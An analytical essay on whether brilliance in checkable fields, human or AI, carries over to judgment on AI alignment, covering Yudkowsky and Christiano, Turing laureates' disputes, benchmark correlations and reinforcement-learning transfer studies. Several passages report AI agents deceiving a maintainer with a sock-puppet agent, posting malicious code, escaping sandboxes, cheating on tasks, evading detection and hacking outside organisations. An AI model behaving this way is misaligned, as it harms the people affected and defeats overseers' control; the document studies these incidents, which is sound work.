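In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky uses 43 numbered points to explain why he expects artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across the board) to kill everyone. He co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Point 40 is about "geniuses" from fields with tight feedback loops, where people can quickly see which results are good and so recognise who is brilliant. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can simply pay such people $5 million each and expect great alignment work.

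He gives three reasons. Such people might not do equally great work without quick feedback. They chose fields where their talent would show, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. And they probably lack the "mysterious gears" that alignment research needs, because few people have them.

The point about feedback agrees with Kahneman and Klein, who trust intuition only where people have practised with quick, clear feedback. Yudkowsky is right to word it cautiously, because ability carries over between fields better than practice does. A brilliant mathematician should therefore lose some, but not all, of their advantage in alignment.

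His point about choice is weaker. Hardly anyone could have made a career in alignment when today's senior mathematicians were students, so we can infer little about them from their choice. The point is stronger against someone who hears the case for alignment now and stays in number theory, although that person may doubt it.

Good judgment about alignment can be rare among mathematicians even if they are much likelier than others to have it. Suppose alignment research takes judgment 4 standard deviations above average, which about 1 person in 32,000 has, and the correlation between mathematical ability and judgment is 0.5. Someone 4 standard deviations above average in mathematics then has about a 1% chance of having that judgment. That is about 330 times the chance for a random person, but a funder would still have to hire about 96 such mathematicians, for $480 million, to expect one with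 the judgment needed. Yudkowsky also concedes that very talented people, especially young ones who are interested and have done the reading, are likelier to contribute than "a random bloke off the street".

Half a billion dollars would be cheap for a solution to alignment, but the funder would also have to work out which of the 96 to listen to. Yudkowsky thinks the newcomers could not tell good alignment work from bad, and that funders couldn't either unless he evaluated everything himself, which he says he lacks the stamina to do. He has slightly more hope for promising large rewards, after the fact, to anyone who produces good work. Funders would then not have to predict who will succeed, but someone would still have to recognise the good work.

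Yudkowsky thinks talent matters. In the better-prepared world he describes, half the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. But he looks for people who notice the dangers on their own, and he considers someone a peer if they could have written his list unprompted. A funder who followed this advice would choose researchers partly by whether they had reached Yudkowsky's conclusions, which is how one of Nguyen's runaway echo chambers can start.

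### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, replied the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Several of the disagreements challenge assumptions in Yudkowsky's argument, though none is about hiring geniuses.

Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He also expects researchers to rely on careful reasoning more than usual for the highest-level questions, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. But he thinks researchers can learn a lot from experiments before that first critical try, for example by studying small models of alignment failures.

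Later events support him on this. In a November 2026 lecture, Christiano described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent trying to complete a task posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent hid the evidence from the software's maintainer and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the request. Researchers can now study such deception in real systems, although stronger systems may deceive people in ways these studies miss.

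Christiano also thinks that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every area of research and development. If this is true of alignment, a funder could hire the 96 mathematicians and keep whatever works, as companies did with the entries on InnoCentive. Otherwise, the money would mostly buy work that nobody can evaluate. Christiano appeals to experience in research and development, where drugs and engines eventually get tested. He is probably right about the experimental part of alignment, but Yudkowsky seems closer to right about strategy, where safety researchers disagree about which proposals are good.

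Christiano also does not accept Yudkowsky as the judge. Yudkowsky bases much of his confidence that alignment is hard on his own experience of working on it. Christiano argues that MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve, so its failure at alignment is weak evidence. He adds that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists would turn out to be mistaken about the Higgs boson, a particle they detected in 2012. He also thinks writing the list does not test who can contribute, since other researchers had described similar difficulties elsewhere. A commenter on his post objected that no other field, including climate change, expects its researchers to have discovered the problem for themselves.

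Christiano would settle disagreements about AI by arguments and predictions. If two mathematicians who have both proved many similar theorems have conflicting intuitions about a theorem, they settle it with a proof, not by comparing careers. Likewise, someone who claims that twenty years of experience support their intuitions about AI should either spell out the argument or predict events better than people who lack those intuitions.

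The two men had already made one such comparison. Christiano put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Since Yudkowsky's estimate was at least twice as high, the result should at least double the odds in favour of the view behind his forecast, which is real but limited evidence. Commenters on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post, disagreed about the wider record. One thought Christiano was ahead, though not by a huge margin, and mentioned the lost bet. Another said that deferring to MIRI's writings would have led them to make bad predictions. So although the two men disagree about a great deal, several years of forecasts have not clearly shown which of them is the better forecaster.

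### Mathematicians who made the move

Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, is the most prominent recent recruit to the field. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he announced at a press conference after the award that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, compared this to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager, and Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* describes the criticism of the move as harsh. Ambrogioni's joke understates how much the two jobs have in common, since parts of alignment research are mathematics.

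In September Tsimerman announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in the San Francisco Bay Area. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he argues that mathematicians suit this work because nobody yet has the right ideas for a safe superintelligence, and mathematicians are extremely comfortable working on problems whose answers they don't know. This is true and probably helps, but a mathematician with an open problem usually knows what would count as a solution, because a proof either works or it doesn't. People who work on alignment strategy also disagree about what would count as a solution.

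Tsimerman's plans resemble what Delbrück and Crick did when they moved into biology. The institute will teach newcomers the existing theories and work with other safety organisations. One of his main questions is how to extract what a neural network has learned from the numbers inside it, and researchers can test the answers by experiment. The institute will skip peer review when speed matters, which removes one of the few checks on conceptual work. Tsimerman has done conceptual work himself, co-writing a 2025 paper on the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all of humanity. The institute's first full research semester starts in January 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

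Mathematically trained people who started working on alignment earlier have produced more. Scott Aaronson, a leading quantum computing theorist, took leave to work at OpenAI in 2022. His best-known result there was a way to watermark AI-written text. A secret key steers the model's choices among likely words, and anyone with the key can later detect the pattern. Scott Garrabrant joined MIRI after a doctorate in mathematics. In 2016 he and his colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. They proved that no efficient betting strategy could win unlimited amounts against those probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

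Christiano won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and studied theoretical computer science. He then helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers and became a standard way to train chatbots.

A proof or an experiment could confirm that each of these methods worked, but it is less clear whether they make powerful AI safer. Watermarking helps people identify AI-written text but does not change a system's aims. Field reports that Hinton and Christiano call human feedback a temporary band-aid, because it rewards a system for getting high scores and does not teach it to help people. This short list is biased towards theorems and tools, which are easy to recognise as contributions. A mathematician could have improved the field's strategy without anyone being able to show it. Nobody has counted the failures,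 as with the physicists who entered biology.

### The Turing Award winners

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Their records are nearly equal, and deep learning is much closer to alignment than number theory is.

Hinton told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared people supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

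Bengio thinks humanity is already losing control of AI. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he named the destruction of humanity as one extreme outcome and called for treaties and institutions like those for nuclear weapons. He gave a warning at least as strong in November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

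LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). On 12 October, LeCun told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He argued that AI improves gradually and in many separate areas, so a system able to dominate humanity cannot suddenly appear. He also thinks that outside mathematics and software, today's AI only reproduces knowledge that people already have. Automatic checkers are most useful in those two fields, so LeCun would presumably give an AI system's proofs little weight as evidence of its judgment elsewhere.

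LeCun and Bengio interpret the AI incidents of summer 2026 differently. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio treats that summer's incidents as misalignment. He writes that agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

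Part of this dispute can be checked, because companies keep records of what they tell their agents to do. Nichols notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents hacked outside organisations without explicit instructions, which counts against LeCun's description. But the records can't show whether better sandboxes would contain a much more capable system, which is the most important question for the future.

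Other leading researchers disagree about the risk from advanced AI. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that many of the people raising the alarm are naive 25-year-olds who have never done real engineering. Inexperience cannot explain the views of Hinton and Bengio, whose credentials are as good as his. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano told a Toronto audience he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, by which he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people are powerless to stop them.

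Some of these experts also have a stake in the answer. LeCun runs a company, AMI Labs, and argues that AI needs a completely new kind of system. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build trustworthy AI, and Canada and Germany have given it 300 million Canadian dollars. Each may have chosen his work because of his beliefs, so the stakes don't show who is wrong. But high intelligence gives little protection against favouring one's own side, so a Turing Award is no reason to ignore these stakes.

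Hinton's and LeCun's past predictions about AI also don't show which of them is more reliable. In 2016 Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but in 2021 radiologists were still in short supply. In January 2022 LeCun argued that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. Each erred in the direction of his present view, Hinton by expecting too much of AI and LeCun by expecting too little.

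### What a split among equals shows

Experts can disagree and still be better than laypeople on average. Suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same chance of being right. The table shows how often they would split two to one, and how often the majority would be right in those cases.

| Chance that each expert is right | Chance of a two-to-one split | Chance that the majority is right after a split |
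|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 72% | 60% |
| 70% | 63% | 70% |
| 90% | 27% | 90% |
| 99% | 3% | 99% |

A split is almost as likely among experts who are right 70% of the time as among people who are guessing, so the disagreement between the laureates does not show that their expertise is worthless. If laureates were right 70% of the time and laypeople 55%, it would still be better to ask a laureate. But the split is strong evidence against near-perfect reliability, because experts who were right 99% of the time would hardly ever disagree.

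The last column shows that counting votes helps less when experts split two to one. The majority is then exactly as likely to be right as a single expert, because the dissenter cancels out one of the other two. In this case the majority may be even weaker evidence, since Hinton and Bengio have known each other's work for decades and may have influenced each other. If one had simply adopted the other's view, the three opinions would amount to one against one, and their records would give no reason to prefer either side.

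The laureates' views are also more complicated than yes or no. LeCun's confidence rests partly on the limits of today's systems, while Hinton worries about systems that don't exist yet, so they could agree about the present and still disagree about the next few years. Evidence about how quickly AI systems gain abilities outside mathematics and software should narrow that part of their disagreement.

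Their shared record still makes some errors unlikely. All three know how neural networks learn, so they probably wouldn't suggest, as a layperson easily could, that engineers could read a network's aims in its code and delete the bad ones. Agreement between people who otherwise disagree is also useful. LeCun calls the sandboxes leaky and horribly designed, and Bengio thinks discussion of AI security has not been robust enough. A developer who can't tell which of them is right about extinction therefore still has good reason to improve its containment.

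The same reasoning applies to AI advisers. If two systems with equally impressive proofs give opposite advice on a safety plan, a developer cannot use the proofs to decide which advice to follow. If ten systems agree, the developer has to ask how independent they are, since ten copies of one model provide little more than one opinion.

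## Whether AI skill at checkable tasks spreads to open-ended ones

An AI system's mathematical record comes entirely from training, so it is good evidence about the system's judgment only if that training also improved its judgment. Researchers look for this kind of spread by comparing many models' scores to see whether those that do well on one test also do well on others, and by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another.

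### How closely models' scores rise together

To measure what a set of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) has in common, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They convert every column to standard units and calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. They then find the weights, one per benchmark, that spread the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise doubling all the weights would widen the spread. This weighted total is the first principal component, and its share of the variance is the fraction of the table's total variation that it accounts for.

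If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the weights are equal, and the first component's share among K benchmarks is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With four benchmarks, the share is 25% if the scores are unrelated, 62.5% if r is 0.5 and 92.5% if r is 0.9.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected scores for 3,862 models and kept 591 that differed enough to count separately. The 12 tests ranged from school arithmetic to European history, and scores on every pair of them were positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 between human mental tests. In a factor analysis, which sets aside whatever is specific to a single test, a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

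Part of the gap between models and people comes from the tests. A benchmark can contain thousands of questions, so luck matters less than it does for a tired person answering 30. Even among the six shortest tests, though, the average correlation was 0.63.

A combined mathematics test, covering statistics, algebra and econometrics, tracked the general factor more closely than any other test. Its correlation with a combined test of law, business ethics and philosophy was 0.84, so a model 2 standard deviations above average in mathematics would be expected to score about 1.7 standard deviations above average on the second test (0.84 × 2). That looks like strong support for credibility transfer.

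Newer models may be less uniform. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) calculated the first principal component separately for models from different periods, using four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
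| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The drop in the last row coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that skills began to separate then, with reasoning models pulling ahead on hard mathematics and science but not on tests of broad knowledge. Four models are far too few to establish this. Even with random scores, the first component for four models would account for roughly 60% of the variance on average, because so few rows can vary in only a few directions. Leading models also had nearly full marks on some of these tests by then, and small differences near the top of a test are partly due to chance. When Krakauer pooled all 22 models with complete scores, the first component still accounted for 93% of the variance.

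*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) has the most recent sample, a leaderboard from 6 July 2026. It covers 421 model configurations (a model at one reasoning setting), 96 of which had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or multi-step jobs that require software tools. The average rank correlation across the 12 benchmarks was 0.79, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

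The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under a statistical rule that Zhu had set in advance. In a second test, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation and three factors accounted for 81%, but this improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. One general score therefore captures most of the differences between models, even on tasks that resemble office work.

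The economic benchmark GDPval is the most relevant to credibility transfer. The leaderboard gives each model an Elo rating on it, based on head-to-head comparisons of the models' work instead of an answer key. Models with good academic scores also do well on GDPval, which is evidence that skill at checkable tasks goes with the ability to produce work that a judge prefers.

### Why the scores rise together

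*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two ways a model's skills could be related. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so raising it improves every skill. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers train each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Credibility would transfer far better in the deep world, because in the contingent one developers have to train open-ended skills separately, and they can only do that if they have some way to tell good performance from bad.

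In Epoch AI's own data, the largest component after the general one favoured models that were good at operating computers and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models clustered at that end. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as well. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the weakness did not last. Outsiders can't easily tell whether general ability caught up or Anthropic invested in mathematics.

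Release dates make the contingent explanation more plausible than the high correlations suggest. Suppose two skills are uncorrelated among models released in the same month, but developers improve both every year. If the standard deviation in each skill due to this progress is twice the standard deviation within a month, the correlation across all models is 2² / (2² + 1²), or 0.8.

Real data show some of this effect. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and that models so far apart in time will rank the same way on almost any test. When Krakauer subtracted the trend in each score with release date, the first component's share on five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%. A similar correction to Zhu's data lowered the general factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with only 96 configurations the true change could be zero.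 Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluded that the dominant factor in one large leaderboard looked like a stand-in for size.

These corrections lower the correlations but do not eliminate them, so release dates are only part of the explanation. The corrections may also remove too much, since newer and larger models may really have more general ability. But a developer choosing between two systems released a few weeks apart should rely on the lower correlation, the one among models released around the same time.

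A more serious limit for credibility transfer is that nearly all these benchmarks have answer keys. Even the test of law, business ethics and philosophy is multiple-choice, and a model can get the questions right by knowing what philosophers have written, which is a different skill from judging which side of an unresolved argument is stronger. The high correlations show that models good at one kind of question with a known answer tend to be good at other kinds that also have known answers. GDPval goes beyond questions with answer keys, but a client can still see most of what is wrong with a finished report or spreadsheet by looking at it. Nobody can check a prediction about how a much more capable AI system will behave in that way.

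A strong general factor can also coexist with odd gaps. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found such a factor across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. They then gave ten recent models a game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes known to be empty. People with a record of their earlier moves scored 0.98 out of 1. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it was given pictures of the boxes with a text description, but only 0.63 with pictures alone, although the text added no information. Newer models have probably closed this gap. The researchers could find it because the game has a score, and a similar gap in a system's judgment about safety plans would be much harder to find.

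### Learning from a checker

Researchers cannot tell from correlations between models how training changes any one of them, so they also run training experiments. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has driven much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming.

Training often starts from a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text but has had little or no practice answering questions. Researchers give the model a problem with a known answer, and it writes several solutions. A program compares the final answer in each solution with the known one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the program runs the code and awards 1 only if the code passes every test.

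An algorithm then uses these scores to change the model. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes one widely used method, in which the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the word choices in the right solutions slightly more likely and those in the wrong ones slightly less likely. A cap discourages large changes in any one step. If all eight solutions are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, so it improves mainly on problems that it sometimes solves.

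The checker grades only the final answer, so a solution can earn 1 despite a bad argument, or 0 because of a slip in the last line of a good one. The model learns whatever habits tend to come before right answers, whether or not they would help with a safety plan. A proof checker such as Lean examines every step, but only of arguments written in its own language.

When a task has no answer key, developers usually replace the checker with a reward model, which scores the whole answer. The rest of the procedure can stay the same, so researchers can swap one for the other and compare the results.

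### One model, two kinds of reward

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the tasks from the effect of the reward. Earlier comparisons had changed both at once, so nobody could tell which caused a difference. Each main run started from the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. Every run used the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts (the questions or requests that a model responds to).

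They varied the prompts and the reward separately. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from a checker or from a reward model that never saw the right answers. Chat requests have no known answers, so only the reward model could score responses to them.

The table shows results on four of the tests, as percentages. MATH500 consists of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval of short programming tasks. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often another language model, acting as judge, prefers the model's answer to an open-ended request over a rival model's. The AlpacaEval figure is corrected for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

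| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

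Training on checkable tasks can improve a model's answers to open-ended ones. Training one model on mathematics with a checker raised its AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, about 45% of the improvement from training directly on chat. On Arena-Hard, the share was about 71%.

Two models, one trained on mathematics with a checker and the other on chat with a reward model, differed by only three questions out of 500 on MATH500. On AlpacaEval, however, the judge preferred the chat-trained model's answers about twice as often. Their mathematics scores alone did not show which was better at open-ended requests. If skill is divided into a part shared across the tests and a part specific to each, both kinds of training raised the shared part, but only chat training added much of the part specific to open-ended requests.

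Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model of the same size, was trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. This is the most worrying result for credibility transfer because, if the same pattern holds for judgment, a system's checkable record could improve for a long time while its advice on uncheckable questions got no better.

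The model needed practice on open-ended requests as well as a reward for handling them well. Replacing the checker with the reward model on mathematics problems raised the AlpacaEval score by only 4.4 points, probably because answers to a mathematics problem differ mainly in whether they are right. The same replacement on questions from many subjects raised it by 12.7 points.

The effect was much weaker in the other direction. Chat training, which never used a right answer, raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did. Even 1,000 chat prompts raised MATH500 from 71.6 to 76.4 and HumanEval from 58.5 to 83.5. A thousand chat prompts can't teach much mathematics or programming, so training seems to have drawn out knowledge the base model already had. Reasoning errors on MATH500 also became less common, so the gains didn't come only from tidier answers.

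If training mostly draws out existing knowledge, part of the jump from 4.3 to 29.9 may be a one-time gain. A base model often fails at open-ended requests because it has never learned to respond to a request, and almost any practice at answering questions would help with that. A system that already works as an assistant has had this benefit, so further training on proofs might improve its open-ended answers much less than the table suggests.

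Yin and colleagues repeated the main comparison on a model with 8 billion parameters. Training on mathematics with a checker raised its AlpacaEval score from 14.2 to 35.6, and training on chat with a reward model raised it to 63.6. They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash rejudge the answers from three of the smaller models. Its scores were much lower and the gap was narrower, at 8.9 for mathematics and 21.9 for chat, but the order was the same.

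The open-ended tasks in these experiments are chat requests that the model answers once, and another AI system judges the answers. The judge can prefer an answer because it is clear, complete and polite, but these qualities don't make advice on alignment correct. The reward model and the judge probably also have similar preferences, since both learned them from their training data. The advantage of chat training therefore partly reflects how well the model learned to write answers that this kind of judge prefers. These results don't show that a system needs more training with reward models before anyone trusts its judgment, because that training could make its advice more persuasive without making it any better.

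### Where training carries over and where it fails

Several studies from 2025 tested transfer between fields where every question had a known answer, which is where transfer should be easiest to find. It was often large between fields that follow strict rules. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on puzzles about algorithms, and it became much better at algebra and geometry. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics, programming or logic puzzles and tested each model on all three.

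| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm puzzles | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% | Stojanovski and colleagues |
| Algorithm puzzles | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% | Stojanovski and colleagues |
| Logic puzzles | Competition mathematics | 56.4% | 68.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Competition mathematics | Logic puzzles | 9.1% | 24.1% | Li and colleagues |
| An arithmetic game | Programming | 67.5% | 29.6% | Li and colleagues |

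The last row shows that training can also damage a skill. Practising an arithmetic game cut a base model's programming score by more than half. When Li and colleagues started from a version of the model that could already follow instructions, the same training lowered the score only from 72.9% to 70.5%. That version also gained less. Training on competition mathematics raised its logic puzzle score by 6.5 points, compared with 15 for the base model. This fits the idea that much of the transfer in a base model is a one-time gain.

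Some of the apparent losses are failures of format. After training on programming, a base model often answered other questions in a form that the grading program couldn't read, though a user might still have found the right answer in the text. These losses are less alarming than a loss of reasoning ability, and they show that a score can change for reasons unrelated to the skill it is meant to measure.

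Transfer became much weaker when the test required interpretation. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the fields the models had trained in and fell by 3.2 points in other fields. Because developers had trained these models in many different ways, Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on subjects that depend on specialised knowledge.

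Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of reasoning involved. Solving an equation follows definite steps, while a legal question may require weighing loosely connected facts and dealing with missing information. Training on the less structured subjects did help with mathematics and programming. Yin and colleagues used a different method and found the same asymmetry between chat and mathematics. Both studies found that skill spreads less from structured problems to unstructured ones, which is the direction credibility transfer requires.

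Alignment strategy is more like the legal questions than the equations, and it is harder than both because even the legal questions in these tests had right answers. A failure to transfer from mathematics to law is therefore a bad sign for transfer from mathematics to alignment strategy. However, the model tested had only 1.5 billion parameters and may have known too little law for any kind of training to help.

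How much a model already knows seems to affect transfer. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,000 problems from each of six fields. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from other fields. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables only when they practised those specific tasks. The researchers suggest that the base models had already been trained on a great deal of text about mathematics, programming and science, so almost any further training could bring out that knowledge, whereas the other skills had to be learned.

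By this account, transfer to alignment depends on what a model learned from ordinary text. Its training data includes many arguments about alignment, some of them bad, and practice at careful reasoning may help it use them better. But it can only draw on good judgment it has already learned from that text, and authors who disagree about alignment strategy can't all have shown good judgment.

Harder training problems did not make transfer stronger. When Cheng and colleagues kept only difficult mathematics problems, the model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on simple programming tasks fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Its score barely changed on one harder test outside mathematics and rose by 3.5 points on another. Transfer to the hardest tasks was also the weakest, which gives less reason to hope that training on research-level proofs will improve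 research-level judgment.

These results resemble those of Thorndike and Woodworth, who found that people carried skill over to a new task only as far as it shared elements with the old one. AI systems seem to transfer more skill than children who take chess lessons, at least between mathematics, programming and puzzles. This may be because those fields share more elements than chess and reading do, or because training draws on knowledge the model already has.

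### Larger models and broader training

Defenders of credibility transfer can reply that small models trained on one kind of task are a poor guide to the systems people want to consult. Leading AI systems are far larger, and their developers train them on many kinds of tasks, using both checkers and reward models. Scale and breadth have produced surprising generalisation before. Epoch AI notes that language models trained only to predict web text began to outperform specialised systems at tasks they had never been trained for. A system trained in mathematics, programming, law and scientific research might learn something common to all of them that no single field could teach.

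Broader training helps on the tasks it includes. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on problems from all six fields, and it did about as well in each field as a model trained only on that field, and sometimes better. Similarly, when Yin and colleagues trained on a mixture of mathematics and chat prompts with one reward model, they kept the mathematics gains and most of the gains on Arena-Hard.

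Evidence that size alone changes the pattern is weaker. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved a model with 32 billion parameters more consistently on competition mathematics than one with 7 billion, but the two models had very similar patterns of transfer between fields. Yin and colleagues found that the gap between mathematics training and chat training was about as wide in their larger model as in their smaller one. On AlpacaEval the gap was 28 points in the larger model and 31 in the smaller, and on Arena-Hard it was 16 and 15. Both comparisons cover a narrow range of sizes, so the pattern could still change in much larger models.

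Later work gives the reply some support. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to prove theorems while directing their own study of textbooks, and also became better at searching for information over many steps and at learning from material supplied with a question. The gains were uneven, at 4.5 points for reasoning with specialised knowledge and 1.2 for applying a system of rules. Models that learned from passages someone else had selected did worse on the search test than before training, so practice at finding and using information seems to have mattered more than the mathematics. This is encouraging because an adviser on alignment also has to work out what it needs to know.

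*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) reports the effects of training in the opposite direction, on open-ended requests to build applications. After this training, the model scored 2.2 points higher on a programming test, 1.8 higher on a test of factual knowledge and 0.3 higher on competition mathematics. These gains are small, so they mainly show that the training did not harm performance elsewhere. They also fit the asymmetry in the 2025 studies, in which training on messier tasks carried over to structured ones.

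The leaderboard that Zhu analysed is the best evidence about systems near the frontier. In July 2026, models with high academic scores also tended to do well on professional tasks. But their developers train them on both kinds of work, so the correlation cannot show that skill at one caused skill at the other. A company could test this by giving one copy of a leading model months of extra training on proofs, giving another copy none, and comparing their work on tasks that neither had practised.

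Even broad training is limited to fields such as law, medicine and office work, which have right answers or at least experienced people who can recognise good work. If skills are mostly separate, as in Epoch AI's contingent world, a system will be good at what its developers could train it on, but its judgment about a safety plan that nobody can test will lag behind. If a deep general ability exists, that judgment may improve along with everything else. Experiments so far show some of both. Skills transfer between similar tasks, but the transfer drops markedly as the tasks become less alike.

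## How AI systems do on questions without an answer key

Almost all the tests described so far had an answer key, and the exceptions, such as AlpacaEval, relied on another AI system to judge the answers. To test models on questions that nobody can settle, some researchers compare a model's opinions with those of experts. Others grade its reasoning against points that experts think good reasoning should cover, or check whether its answers are consistent with one another.

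### Rating proposals for safety research

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weak ones, working through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Every proposal was for an experiment, and people have to decide whether an experiment is worth running before they have results.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the programme's fellows. They showed each one to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked what question might have motivated it. One of the questions was why defences against malicious instructions do well on standard tests but fail against new attacks in real use. They discarded questions that were vague or gave away the original idea, added some of their own, and ended up with 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering left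 three per question, or 135 in all.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated these proposals, four researchers to each question. Working alone, each gave every proposal an overall score from 1, for typical output from a language model, to 5, for something a full-time safety researcher might have proposed. They also recorded their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

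The two pairs did not discuss the questions with each other, so Baig and colleagues could measure how often a researcher in one pair preferred the same proposal as a researcher in the other. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

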